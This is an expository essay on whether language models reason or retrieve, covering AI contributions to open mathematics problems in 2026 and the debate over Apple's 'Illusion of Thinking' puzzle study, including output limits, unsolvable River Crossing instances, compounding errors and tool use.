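That changed in 2026. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* says that by July, AI systems had made significant contributions to research mathematics on their own, for example on the unit distance problem (how many pairs among $n$ points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart). On 6 October, OpenAI published an unreleased model's work on 372 open problems. According to Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, 63% of these were full solutions and another 27% solved special cases. About 42% came with a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a program check every step, much as VAL checks a plan. OpenAI soon withdrew three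 of the proofs and repaired 14 others.

The model attempted about 4,000 problems that mathematicians had failed to solve, and it made progress on roughly 9% of them.

OpenAI's release accounted for only some of the recent results. In December, djbinder (2026) wrote in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* that AI systems, or people with heavy AI assistance, had solved dozens of open problems in the previous few months. One was the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, which Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved in November with the company's internal Claude models.

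A model that solves a problem listed as open may have retrieved a forgotten solution, because such lists can be out of date. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 problems on a website of questions posed by Paul Erdős changed from "open" to "solved" between January 2024 and August 2025, and that some of them had been solved years earlier without anyone updating the list. This is a real worry for obscure problems, but not for the Riemann hypothesis, because a published proof of it would have been noticed.

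A model could disprove a general statement by trying a great many cases until it found one where the statement fails. But this could explain only a minority of OpenAI's 372 results, since Leech and colleagues note that only 21% of them were counterexamples.

### Is recombining known methods retrieval?

A sceptic can accept all this and still say that the models retrieved the parts. The mathematician Roman Sauer gives a good example in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026). His favourite trick is to replace a manifold (a curved space of any dimension) with a related object from a different branch of mathematics. He used it in a paper with Sabine Braun, and Hannah Alpert extended that work in another. The trick and both papers appeared in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that Sauer says "could not be farther apart". The model evidently got the trick from the literature.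 Sauer still calls the solutions deeply creative, and notes that mathematicians are said to have only a few tricks each that they reuse.

Whether this counts as retrieval depends on how broadly one defines the word. Kambhampati holds that language models are good at knowing the relevant pieces and bad at assembling them. A correct new proof is evidence against that view, because a long proof is almost all assembly and one invalid step ruins it.

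He could reply that the model assembles the steps by guessing and a checker then throws out the bad guesses, as in LLM-Modulo. Checking surely helps, but it can't explain most of the success. With 100 plausible moves at each of 20 steps, there would be $10^{40}$ possible sequences, too many for any checker to get through. Leech and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's results took an average of about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computation. The model must have been choosing good moves most of the time.

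If "retrieval" also covers choosing well among known methods and combining them correctly, it covers most of what mathematicians do. The claim that models only retrieve would then be compatible with any proof they could produce, so testing it would be pointless.

Narrower versions of the claim can be tested. The first, that models reproduce whole solutions, is false for the strongest models. The second is that models apply the nearest familiar method without checking that it fits. *MATH-Perturb* found that this was true of some errors by models from 2024, but this version is hard to reconcile with a model that applies a trick to two distant problems and gets both right. The third is that models can combine methods from their training data but can't invent one. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, writes of "clever new ideas" in all 372 of OpenAI's papers, which would contradict this, although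 it takes an expert in each area to tell whether an idea is new or just unfamiliar. A cleaner test would be to train a model only on mathematics written before some technique existed, then give it problems that need the technique.

None of this shows how a model finds the right combination. It might try many approaches and drop most of them, or it might have learned to recognise which approach will work. OpenAI published its prompts and a condensed summary of the model's attempts for only ten of the problems, so outsiders can't count the failed attempts on the rest.

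## What did the 2025 puzzle study find?

In June 2025, *The Illusion of Thinking*, by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, reported that reasoning models' accuracy fell to almost zero once a puzzle passed a certain size. Several of the researchers had also worked on *GSM-Symbolic*. The dispute over that paper was difficult to settle because changing the numbers in a mathematics problem can make it harder by an unknown amount. This time they used puzzles that keep the same rules but can be made larger one piece at a time. They revised *The Illusion of Thinking* that November.

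The group had first compared pairs of closely related models on existing mathematics tests. One model in each pair writes a reasoning trace and the other doesn't. Both got the same total number of tokens, so the model without a trace could make more attempts. A problem counted as solved if any attempt was right. On 500 problems from the MATH collection, the two kinds of model did about equally well. The reasoning models did better on the 2024 AIME, an American competition exam, and their lead was larger on the 2025 exam.

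This could mean that the newer exam requires more reasoning, or that the older problems had leaked into the training data, which would help both kinds of model and hide the difference between them. Leakage seems likely, because people did better on the 2025 exam than on the 2024 one, while the models did worse. The group couldn't separate the two explanations using mathematics tests, so they used puzzles, where they could set the size exactly, state all the rules in the prompt and have a program check every move.

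Puzzles don't get rid of leakage, though. Goedecke (2025), in *The illusion of "The Illusion of Thinking"*, asks why anyone worried about leakage would choose puzzles with famous solutions, and the revised paper acknowledges that standard programs for solving them are probably in the training data. The main advantage of the puzzles is that researchers can control their size, so a model that has memorised the solution for four disks can't solve the eight-disk version by repeating it.

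### The four puzzles

In the Tower of Hanoi, $N$ disks of different sizes sit on the first of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom. The solver has to move them all to the third peg, one at a time, without ever putting a disk on a smaller one. Before the largest disk can move, the other $N-1$ must all go to the spare peg, and afterwards they must all move again. The smallest number of moves is therefore $M(N) = 2M(N-1) + 1$, with $M(1) = 1$, which gives

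$$M(N) = 2^N - 1.$$

Each extra disk roughly doubles the length of the solution.

Checker Jumping has a row of $N$ red checkers, an empty space and $N$ blue checkers, and the two colours have to swap sides. A checker can slide forward into the space or jump forward over one checker of the other colour. Each of the $2N$ checkers has to advance $N+1$ places. Every red checker also has to pass every blue one, which takes $N^2$ jumps, and each jump covers two places instead of one. The number of moves is therefore

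$$2N(N+1) - N^2 = (N+1)^2 - 1.$$

Every solution has exactly this length, because checkers can't move backwards. For the same reason, a wrong move can't be undone.

River Crossing has $N$ actors, each with their own agent, and a boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent, on either bank or in the boat, unless their own agent is there too. The boat holds two people when there are two or three pairs, and three people when there are more. Three pairs need 11 crossings.

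Blocks World is a version of Blocksworld in which moving a block counts as one move instead of two actions. According to *Beware general claims about generalizable reasoning*, a LessWrong post about the study, the blocks start in two equal stacks and the solver has to combine them into one stack in a given order, with room for only one more stack. The table rule doesn't work because there isn't space to lay out all the blocks separately.

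Shojaee and colleagues call $N$ the puzzle's complexity. As the LessWrong post points out, this differs from computational complexity, which is the amount of work needed to find a solution. A Hanoi solution can be extremely long and still take almost no thought to find.

### The test

Most of the experiments compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its reasoning mode, and DeepSeek R1 with its non-reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek V3. The group chose these models because their reasoning traces were visible, unlike those of OpenAI's models. The group also tested OpenAI's o3-mini at two settings and a smaller model derived from R1, but only for accuracy. The Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens per attempt. None of the models could use tools.

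Each model attempted each size of each puzzle 25 times. A simulator checked each answer move by move, and only a valid plan counted as correct. In the Tower of Hanoi, a solution didn't have to be the shortest. The group excluded answers that didn't follow the requested format.

With 25 attempts, a measured accuracy of 50% has a margin of error of about 20 points. A model that solves 10% of puzzles of a given size would still have about a 7% chance of failing all 25. Small differences between models could therefore easily be due to chance, and a measured accuracy of zero may really be a few percent, but a drop from nearly always right to nearly always wrong is too large to be chance.

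### Accuracy

On the smallest puzzles, the ordinary models did at least as well as the reasoning models and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles. On the largest puzzles, both kinds failed almost every time, and giving the ordinary models more attempts didn't help.

The size at which accuracy collapsed varied between models and even more between puzzles:

| Puzzle | How the solution grows | Where reasoning models had typically collapsed |
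|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | $2^N - 1$ moves | 8 or 9 disks (255 or 511 moves) |
| Checker Jumping | $(N+1)^2 - 1$ moves | 4 checkers of each colour (24 moves) |
| River Crossing | Roughly in proportion to $N$ | 3 pairs (11 moves) |
| Blocks World | Roughly in proportion to $N$ | About 30 blocks |

DeepSeek R1 solved 18.2% of eight-disk towers, but its accuracy collapsed at nine disks. In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus reads the paper's charts as showing that Claude solved a little under 80% of seven-disk towers and almost no eight-disk towers.

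This drop is too steep to come from occasional slips alone. If Claude solved 80% of 127-move towers and made mistakes at a constant rate, it should have solved about $0.8^2$, or 64%, of 255-move towers, but it solved almost none. Either mistakes became much more common as the tower grew, or Claude changed its approach to the puzzle.

### Shorter traces on harder puzzles

As the puzzles grew, the models at first wrote longer traces. Near the size where accuracy collapsed, the traces started to get shorter, although most were well under the token limit. The effect was strongest in o3-mini and weaker in Claude.

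Shojaee and colleagues interpret the shorter output as a limit on how well reasoning models can scale up their effort. They expected a model with tokens to spare to use more of them on a harder problem. However, the measurement only shows that the models wrote less, and a model might write less because it judged the full list of moves too long to write. Goedecke found a trace for ten disks in which R1 called writing the full list "impossible".

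Either way, the change in length makes it more likely that the models used a different method on the larger puzzles. If so, the difference in accuracy between seven and nine disks doesn't measure how much worse a model gets at a single method.

### Right and wrong attempts within a trace

The researchers also looked at when Claude 3.7 Sonnet found correct solutions. They prompted models to write the complete move list for every solution considered, so a program could extract the lists from the traces. The simulator checked each list, and the researchers recorded how far through the trace it appeared.

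On easy puzzles, Claude often found a correct solution early and then wrote incorrect ones, which the paper calls overthinking. On medium-sized puzzles, it usually wrote incorrect solutions first and correct ones late. On the largest puzzles, it wrote no correct solutions. When Claude failed, it often settled on an early wrong answer and spent the rest of the trace on it.

In Tower of Hanoi puzzles with one to four disks, attempts got less accurate over the course of a trace. With five to seven disks, they got slightly more accurate, and with eight or more, they were almost never right at any point.

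The medium-sized puzzles provide the best evidence that longer traces are useful, because Claude replaced wrong solutions with right ones. The evidence of overthinking is weaker, because the researchers counted only the first appearance of each list of moves in a trace. If Claude found the right answer immediately, repeated it five times and later tried one wrong answer, the data would contain one early success and one late failure, even though six of its seven answers were right.

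In one published trace, Claude solved a two-disk tower, which takes three moves, on its first attempt and then repeated the solution six times. The repeats were wasteful, but none was wrong. Claude did some of this rechecking because it thought the description of the goal contained a typo.

Another trace, from River Crossing with two pairs, shows a more serious problem. Claude first considered sending both actors across. This can lead to a solution if one actor returns, both agents cross, and that actor's agent goes back for them. But Claude rejected the idea on the mistaken grounds that the returning actor would meet the other actor's agent without their own agent present. Both agents were on that bank. Claude eventually submitted a different plan and declared it correct, although its third crossing broke the rule against this.

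The prompt's example of the answer format was a valid solution to this puzzle. Claude apparently did not copy it or identify it as a solution, which is hard to explain as retrieval of the nearest stored answer. The trace looks more like a search that failed because Claude made errors about which moves were legal, although a trace may not reflect how the network produced the answer.

### Why 31 moves were easier than 11

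Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, almost every time. It failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. So solution length can't be the only thing that makes a puzzle hard for Claude.

River Crossing with six people has fewer possible positions than Tower of Hanoi with five disks, so the number of positions doesn't explain why it is harder, either. The six people and the boat can each be on one of two banks, which gives at most $2^7 = 128$ arrangements, many of them forbidden. Five disks on three pegs have $3^5 = 243$. A program could search all the positions of either puzzle in an instant.

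Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the models had seen few examples of River Crossing with more than two pairs. In the revised paper, they claim more broadly that how hard a puzzle is for a model depends more on the solution patterns in its training data than on the puzzle's computational complexity. This would fit the retrieval view well.

The Tower of Hanoi is also more mechanical than River Crossing. The solver can move the smallest disk every other turn, always in the same direction around the pegs, and make the only legal move with another disk in between. If the direction is right, this solves a tower of any size without search. River Crossing has no similarly simple routine, so a solver has to consider different crossings and check that each one is safe. Claude might do better at the Tower of Hanoi because it has seen more examples, because it only has to follow a rule, or both.

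Examples of the three-pair puzzle aren't rare online. *Beware general claims about generalizable reasoning* notes that Wikipedia has a solution under an older name, the jealous husbands problem. The post reports that models seemed to do much better when the prompt used a familiar name for the puzzle, and that Claude sometimes gave the right answer even when its trace hadn't reached it. The online examples undermine the group's specific explanation, but the trials support the more general one, since a familiar name seems to have helped Claude recall the answer. A systematic test using several unfamiliar stories with the same rules would be much stronger evidence than these informal trials.

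### What the authors concluded

Shojaee and colleagues concluded that reasoning models fail to develop problem-solving abilities that generalise to larger planning tasks. In the original version of the paper, they also suggested that current approaches may be running into fundamental barriers to general reasoning. As further support, they reported that giving models the solution algorithm didn't noticeably help.

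Mirzadeh thought the traces showed that the models' "process is not logical and intelligent". He told Marcus that the argument wasn't that models have limits and people don't. Marcus saw the results as confirming what he had argued since 1998, that neural networks generalise well to cases like their training data but tend to break down outside it. Kambhampati gave Marcus a milder interpretation, in which reasoning models learn to approximate an algorithm's steps over longer and longer stretches. This matches the Kambhampati group's idea of an inference horizon.

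The measurements show that these models couldn't reliably write out solutions of arbitrary length, even for puzzles with simple, well-known procedures. A program that followed the Hanoi rule would have kept working at eight disks. But the measurements don't show that the models weren't reasoning on the smaller puzzles, where they often corrected their mistakes. They also don't establish why performance collapsed. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) attributes the collapse to the test's output format and faulty puzzles, but the group disputes this explanation.

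The claim about fundamental barriers is the hardest to support, because it concerns future models as well as the ones in the study. According to the paper's own limitations section, the puzzles cover only a narrow range of reasoning tasks. The models have also been superseded, and Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists one of them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, as retired on 19 February 2026.

Later models did much better. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025), GPT-5-mini solved 73% of a set of Tower of Hanoi problems of increasing size without the paper's added planning agents. GPT-5's 1,729-action lift plan was also longer than the 1,023 moves needed for ten disks, so the collapse at eight or nine disks wasn't a general limit on the length of correct plans that language models can write.

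## Do output limits and faulty puzzles explain the collapse?

The best-known objection to the Apple study is Alex Lawsen's *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking*, dated 10 June 2025 and also called *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*. It argues that accuracy collapsed because of how the Apple group designed and marked the test. Lawsen came up with the main idea, ran the experiments and noticed that some of the puzzles were impossible, while Claude Opus, one of Anthropic's models, did most of the writing.

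Lawsen hadn't expected the comment to go viral. Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, reproduces a post in which Lawsen says the comment was supposed to be obvious satire. The Decoder describes it as a joke filled with errors, and Marcus dismissed it on those grounds in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*.

Some of the errors were serious. An early version assumed that a model solving the Tower of Hanoi writes out the whole list of moves again after every move. At ten tokens per move (the text said five, but the formula used ten), a solution of $M$ moves would then take

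$$10(1 + 2 + \cdots + M) = 5M(M+1)$$

tokens. That is about 81,000 for seven disks, which is more than the 64,000 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could write. The result seemed to explain the collapse neatly, but Claude solved nearly 80% of seven-disk towers, so it can't have been writing that much. Commenters pointed out that models don't repeat the list like this, and Lawsen moved the calculation to an appendix.

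None of this settles whether the comment's other objections are right. One is a mathematical fact that anyone can check, and other researchers have tested some of the others.

### Did the models run out of room?

The corrected comment assumes that a model writes the list of moves once, at ten tokens per move:

| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the list | Share of a 64,000-token budget |
|---|---|---|---|
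| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 4% |
| 9 | 511 | 5,110 | 8% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 16% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 64% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 128% |

The budget is therefore enough for 12 disks but not 13. *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"* (Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan, 2025) estimates eight tokens per move and reaches the same limit, since 13 disks would take 65,528 tokens. But the models had typically collapsed by eight or nine disks, so the limit doesn't correspond to the sizes at which they failed, contrary to what Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan say.

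The reasoning trace also takes up part of the budget. Khan and colleagues estimate that the trace takes 10,000 to 20,000 tokens for moderately hard puzzles. Even after a 20,000-token trace, a model would have room to write the nine-disk solution eight times.

Lawsen concedes that most of the models failed well before they would have run out of tokens, but argues that they chose to stop. In one replication, a model wrote that the pattern continued but that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". DeepSeek R1 similarly said that writing the full list for ten disks was "impossible". On this view, the models know the method but misjudge how much they can write or don't think the full list is worth writing.

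Shojaee and colleagues reply that the models made wrong moves long before the end of the solution. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 or 50 of 255 (their paper gives both figures). With ten disks, it came within about the first 100 of 1,023 moves. A model that only stopped early would have left a correct but unfinished list. The group also removed puzzles with more than 12 disks from the revised paper, so it no longer includes the sizes whose solutions couldn't fit within the output limit.

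This is a good reply to the claim that models ran out of room, but it doesn't completely rule out that they work less carefully when the list of moves is long. A model might write out a long list without keeping track of the disks, and so make early mistakes on a puzzle it could have solved with more care. Counting how many failed answers broke a rule and how many just stopped would help to separate these explanations.

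Another objection was that models normally choose each token partly at random, so a long list of moves gives them many chances to pick a bad one. Shojaee and colleagues tested this by making R1 always choose the most probable token. R1 then collapsed at eight disks instead of nine, so random choice was not the main cause. But this setting doesn't prevent every slip, because R1 will still write a wrong move whenever it gives that move the highest probability.

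### Solving the tower in stages

If long answers are the problem, asking for a few moves at a time should help. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tried this with Gemini 2.5 Pro on towers of three to ten disks. Each prompt gave the current position and asked for a fixed number of moves, and the next prompt continued from there, so no answer was long enough to need cutting short.

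The model still failed consistently from about eight disks. The researchers also had two copies of the model take turns and discuss the puzzle, but the pair did worse, struggling with as few as four disks. In most trials, they made legal moves back and forth without getting closer to a solution.

This is the best evidence that output limits don't explain the collapse at eight or nine disks. But each size had only ten trials, and a model with a true success rate of 25% would fail all ten about 6% of the time.

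Working in stages also changes the task, because a model that starts from a half-finished tower has to work out where it is in the solution and can't just continue a familiar sequence from the beginning. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) argues that asking for the whole list at once may favour models, because they can recite solutions from their training data. Stages also don't reduce the total number of moves, so the collapse could still come from small errors adding up, as *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) proposes.

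### River crossings that nobody can solve

The original Apple paper included River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat for three people. These puzzles have no solution, and the paper counted every answer to them as a failure.

To see why six pairs can't cross, consider where everyone is each time the boat lands:

1. If there are agents on both banks, every actor must be on the same bank as their own agent. Otherwise they would be with someone else's agent without their own, which the rules forbid. Each bank therefore holds only complete pairs.
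2. All six agents start on the near bank and can't cross in one trip, so some crossing has to split them up. It carries at most three agents, which means that at most three pairs are then on the far bank.
3. Someone has to bring the boat back. If all the agents on the far bank return, the split is undone. Otherwise, exactly one pair has to return, because the boat can't hold two pairs and nobody can leave their partner behind. At most two pairs are then on the far bank.
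4. At least four pairs are now on the near bank. Sending one pair across only brings the far bank back to three pairs. The other option is to send all the remaining agents at once, but there are at least four of them and the boat holds three.

The group can therefore never get more than three pairs across, and the same argument applies to any larger group. With five pairs, only three agents remain at the last step, so they can cross together and their actors can follow.

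A four-person boat works for any number of pairs, because it can repeatedly take two pairs over and bring one back. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) independently confirmed the limits for smaller boats, finding no solutions above three pairs with a two-person boat or above five with a three-person boat. With a four-person boat, it found solutions at every size tested.

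Lawsen was therefore right about the impossible puzzles. Shojaee and colleagues restricted the revised analysis to fewer than six pairs. In their reply, they say only that the "puzzle dynamics shift considerably" at six, and don't state that the puzzles had no solution. But they point out that most of the failures began at three pairs, where a solution takes 11 crossings, and that the first mistake came as early as the fourth crossing. The impossible puzzles can't explain those failures.

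Lawsen also claims that models got zero for correctly recognising that the puzzles were impossible, but the comment gives no examples. Even a correct verdict might have been luck. When Khan and colleagues tested OpenAI's o4-mini without tools, it sometimes declared solvable puzzles "logically impossible". It failed on every non-trivial size they tried, including five pairs with a three-person boat, which can be solved. If a model wrongly calls that puzzle impossible, the same verdict on six pairs would be correct, but the model would have reached it through faulty reasoning.

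Lawsen also objects that the Blocks World prompt specified the "minimum sequence of moves", although the simulator accepted any valid plan. A model that followed the instruction may therefore have had a harder task than the simulator required. The prompt in the revised Apple paper specifies only a sequence of moves. Nobody has shown how much this wording affected the scores.

### A hundred pairs were easier than five

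Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated the River Crossing test using only solvable puzzles. Gemini 2.5 Pro had little trouble with two or three pairs, which need only a two-person boat. So the failures at three pairs were a weakness of the models Apple tested, not of reasoning models in general.

Gemini also solved puzzles with as many as 100 pairs when the boat held four. It had the most difficulty with four and five pairs when the boat held three, and it used the most tokens on those puzzles.

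The result for 100 pairs is less impressive than it sounds. Taking two pairs over and bringing one back gets one more pair across each time, and the last trip takes the final two. For $N$ pairs, this takes

$$2(N-2) + 1 = 2N - 3$$

crossings, or 197 for 100 pairs. A solver that notices the rule only has to repeat it, so success isn't evidence of much search. But it does show that Gemini could write nearly 200 correct steps in a row, which is far more than the 11 that defeated the Apple group's models.

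Five pairs with a three-person boat can cross in 11 trips, but the middle steps of the solution are almost entirely forced. Three actors have to be on the far bank while all the agents are still on the near one. Those actors' three agents then join them, one pair returns, and the three agents now on the near bank cross together. Moving only complete pairs never works, so the solver has to abandon the most obvious method twice.

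Dellibarda Varela and colleagues similarly attribute the difficulty to the small number of workable routes. The result resembles Gemini 3 Pro's later performance in Blocksworld, which was good when a simple rule gave the shortest plan and much worse when it didn't. The result also weakens the Apple group's suggestion that the models failed at River Crossing because they had rarely seen more than two pairs, since examples with 100 pairs must be far rarer than examples with five.

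### A program instead of a list

Lawsen's last main objection is that a list of moves is the wrong way to answer. In a small trial, Lawsen asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 for a Lua program that prints the solution for 15 disks. That solution has 32,767 moves and would take about 328,000 tokens to write out. Lawsen reports that the models answered in under 5,000 tokens with very high accuracy. Lawsen says there was no money for enough trials to support firm statistics.

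A correct program can be very short:

```
function hanoi(n, from, to, spare)
  if n == 0 then return end
  hanoi(n - 1, from, spare, to)
  print(n, from, to)
  hanoi(n - 1, spare, to, from)
end

hanoi(15, 1, 3, 2)
```

The function moves the smaller disks off the largest one, moves the largest disk, and then puts the smaller disks back on top of it. It calls itself with one disk fewer to do the first and last steps.

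The trial is decent evidence that the models had a correct method for towers much larger than the ones they failed to solve move by move. But writing a function that solves 15 disks is no harder than writing one that solves three, because only the number in the last line changes. The trial therefore can't show whether ability declines as the puzzle grows. This function is also one of the most common examples in programming textbooks, so a model could have recalled it whole.

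Shojaee and colleagues say they didn't allow tools because standard programs exist for all four puzzles, and they think running one wouldn't show whether a model understands the problem. They compare it to a mathematics exam, where the teacher already knows the answer and wants to see whether the student can work it out without software.

Others object to testing a model without tools. The AI researcher Lawrence Chan, quoted in The Decoder, notes that ordinary chatbots can run code, and asks why we should judge the language model separately from the system around it. This argument is persuasive if the question is what an AI product can do. It is less relevant to whether a model searches for a plan itself, since the code it runs may do the searching.

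The Apple group also asks how a model that can't reliably carry out a sequence of steps could be expected to write complex code. But writing a program and following one by hand are different skills. Many programmers could write the Hanoi function but would make a mistake somewhere in 32,767 moves.

River Crossing is a better test of whether writing a program takes more than recall, because the solver has to turn an unusual safety rule into code. Khan and colleagues let o4-mini and GPT-4o, which isn't a reasoning model, run Python. Both solved puzzles with up to five pairs, usually with a breadth-first search, which explores every position one crossing away, then two, and so on. This method is also well known, but it works only if the model describes the puzzle correctly.

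A full search is impractical with twenty pairs and a four-person boat, because the 40 people and the boat can be arranged in about two trillion ways before the safety rule excludes any. GPT-4o made up a plausible rule, ran it and submitted the result without detecting that it broke the constraints. o4-mini's first rule was also wrong, but its program simulated the crossings and detected the mistake. o4-mini then switched to a rule that moves people in pairs and checked that it worked.

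o4-mini tried a method, evaluated it and chose another, which is search in the ordinary sense and is hard to explain as recall of a single stored program. But these are individual examples, so they don't establish a success rate, and they don't show that o4-mini could have found the mistake without running code. When it had to work in text alone, it failed at five pairs.

### Later tests of these puzzles

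Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, tested newer models on nine puzzles, including three of Apple's, at increasing levels of difficulty. The ranking depended heavily on the puzzle. Only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 still succeeded at the fourth level of the Tower of Hanoi. Only Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Pro held up in River Crossing, and GPT-5 Pro lasted longest in Checker Jumping. A single general limit on reasoning would not explain why GPT-5 Pro did better on River Crossing and Checker Jumping, which need more search, and worse on the Tower of Hanoi, which mostly needs a routine.

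Utsho and colleagues take the sharp drops in accuracy as a sign of brittle pattern matching, and say that genuine reasoning should decline gradually. But each extra disk doubles the number of moves, so by their formula for the chance of success, accuracy would also drop sharply for a model with a small, constant error rate on each move. They record a "collapse" whenever a model gives no complete, readable answer within its budget, and count an answer that breaks the rules as an ordinary failure. Some of the collapses could therefore come from the output limits that Lawsen described.

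In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) asked how far models could get if the test were organised differently. They work at EPFL, a Swiss university, and at Apple. They put the solution strategy in the prompt and called the model separately for each move of Checker Jumping. If several attempts at a move disagreed, the system had the model continue for eight moves from nearby positions and took a vote. The models could not run code.

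With this system, GPT-5.2 solved 80% of puzzles with 17 checkers of each colour, which take 323 moves. The models Apple tested had collapsed at four of each colour, or 24 moves. The comparison is uneven because GPT-5.2 is newer and was given the strategy. But it shows that language models can complete far longer solutions without code when another program divides up the work and resolves disagreements. Dividing the work alone had not helped Gemini 2.5 Pro with the Tower of Hanoi, possibly because Gemini had to work out how to continue from each position, whereas GPT-5.2 was given the strategy every time.

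A sharp drop can also occur when the answer isn't a long list. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) used a different task, built to be unlike anything in the training data, and made it deeper by adding steps. Simple guessing would be right about once in 220 attempts, which suggests that the answers were short. The table shows how often two 2026 models were right without tools:

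| Depth | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| 127 | 3 of 100 | 3 of 100 |
| 255 | 1 of 100 | 0 of 100 |

Every request at the two greater depths ran to completion, so neither cut-off answers nor impossible puzzles explain these results. When a model could write and run code, it got 44 of 50 right (88%). The 2026 models could evidently work out what to compute in most cases but could not reliably do the computation in text.

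## Do models fail to find the plan or to carry it out?

The Apple group counted a list of moves as a failure if it contained a single illegal move. A model that couldn't find a method for solving the Tower of Hanoi therefore got the same score as one that used the right method but misplaced a disk at move 200. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that the models Apple tested mostly failed in the second way. They separate planning (deciding which steps to take, and in what order) from execution (carrying the steps out), and think researchers have mistaken failures of execution for failures to reason.

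### How small errors add up

By the same calculation as for the renamed planning problems, a model that gets each step right with probability $p$ gets $T$ steps right in a row with probability $p^T$, if its errors are independent and it never corrects one. For an even chance of finishing, it needs $p = 0.5^{1/T}$:

| Disks | Moves | Accuracy per move for an even chance | Errors allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
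| 5 | 31 | 97.8% | 1 in 45 |
| 7 | 127 | 99.46% | 1 in 184 |
| 8 | 255 | 99.73% | 1 in 368 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 99.93% | 1 in 1,476 |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | 99.99993% | 1 in 1.5 million |

A model that gets each move right 99% of the time will therefore usually solve five disks and almost never solve ten. Sinha and colleagues point out that small gains in accuracy also compound. Raising accuracy from 99% to 99.9% looks like a tiny improvement on a test of single steps, but it increases the number of steps a model has an even chance of completing from 69 to 693.

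### Where the first mistakes came

Shojaee and colleagues pointed out in their reply to critics that the first illegal move typically came around move 40 or 50 with 8 disks and around move 100 with 10. With 12 disks, it sometimes came before move 50.

A constant error rate explains some of the Apple results well and others badly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved nearly 80% of seven-disk towers, which implies about one mistake in 570 moves. The table uses that rate for Claude and the equivalent one for DeepSeek R1:

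| Result | What a constant error rate predicts |
|---|---|
| R1 solved 18.2% of eight-disk towers and collapsed at nine disks | 3.3% at nine disks, so 25 attempts would all fail about 43% of the time |
| Claude solved almost no eight-disk towers | 64% solved |
| With eight disks, the first mistake came around move 40 or 50 | Mistakes spread almost evenly over the 255 moves, around move 120 on average |
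| Claude failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11 crossings | 98% solved, if a crossing were as easy as a Hanoi move |

Claude's collapse at eight disks and the position of the first mistakes need a special explanation, but R1's collapse at nine doesn't. The shortest solution for eight disks begins by moving the top six to the third peg, so its first 63 moves are the six-disk solution. Claude could usually solve towers of that size. If it made mistakes by move 40 of the larger tower, the same moves had become harder because there were more disks underneath.

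Neither the moves themselves nor their position in the list can explain that. Claude may have stopped keeping track of the disks, as suggested earlier. Its traces could show whether it did, but the published analysis checks only the lists of moves in them.

Shojaee and colleagues also find it suspicious that models sometimes failed earlier with 12 disks than with 10. This is weaker evidence, because an attempt with 12 disks will often fail earlier than one with 10 by chance. A model that makes a mistake on 1% of moves has a 39% chance of failing within the first 50 moves and a 37% chance of getting past 100. A difference this large between the averages over all attempts would be harder to attribute to chance.

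Errors may also not be independent. The formula in *A model of errors in transformers* drops this assumption because $p^T$ fitted the data badly. It assumes that small inaccuracies in attention, the mechanism by which a model looks back at earlier text, build up over a long task until one of them tips the model into writing a wrong token. Accuracy then depends on the length of the task $c$, a noise rate $r$, and the number of ways $q$ in which the output can plausibly go wrong. When $q = 2$, the formula simplifies to

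$$a = 1 - e^{-1/(rc^2)}.$$

Accuracy stays near 100% for short tasks and then drops quickly. If accuracy is 80% at 127 moves, this version predicts 33% at 255. That is closer to Claude's result than 64%, but still much too high. The general formula matched most of the results from about 200,000 prompts on eight repetitive tasks, but failed completely in one case.

### The temperature-zero test

The Apple group set R1's temperature to zero to remove random choice from its output. In the Tower of Hanoi, this made R1 collapse only one disk earlier, but the effect in Blocks World was far larger, with R1 collapsing at four blocks. At the normal temperature, it had solved 44.1% of attempts with four blocks and did not collapse until 30.

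The test is a poor measure of R1's accuracy at temperature zero, though. The Tower of Hanoi and the Apple version of Blocks World both have only one puzzle of each size, and at temperature zero a model gives nearly the same answer every time, so twenty-five attempts provide little more information than one. If R1's most probable answer to the four-block puzzle contains a mistake, its measured accuracy on that puzzle drops to about zero, even if many of its other possible answers are right.

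### Giving the models the algorithm

When Shojaee and colleagues added a solution algorithm to the prompt, the models still collapsed at about the same puzzle sizes. The group found this surprising because following a method should take much less work than discovering one. Critics replied that the models already knew the Hanoi algorithm, so including it in the prompt couldn't help. The group then ran the same test on Checker Jumping, which is less familiar, and got a similar result.

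The Checker Jumping algorithm, though, is a backtracking search, which tries each possible move in turn, continues from the new position, and goes back when it gets stuck. The prompt doesn't define the function that tries a move. A model following the algorithm by hand would still have to search for the solution, exploring dead ends and remembering where to return to.

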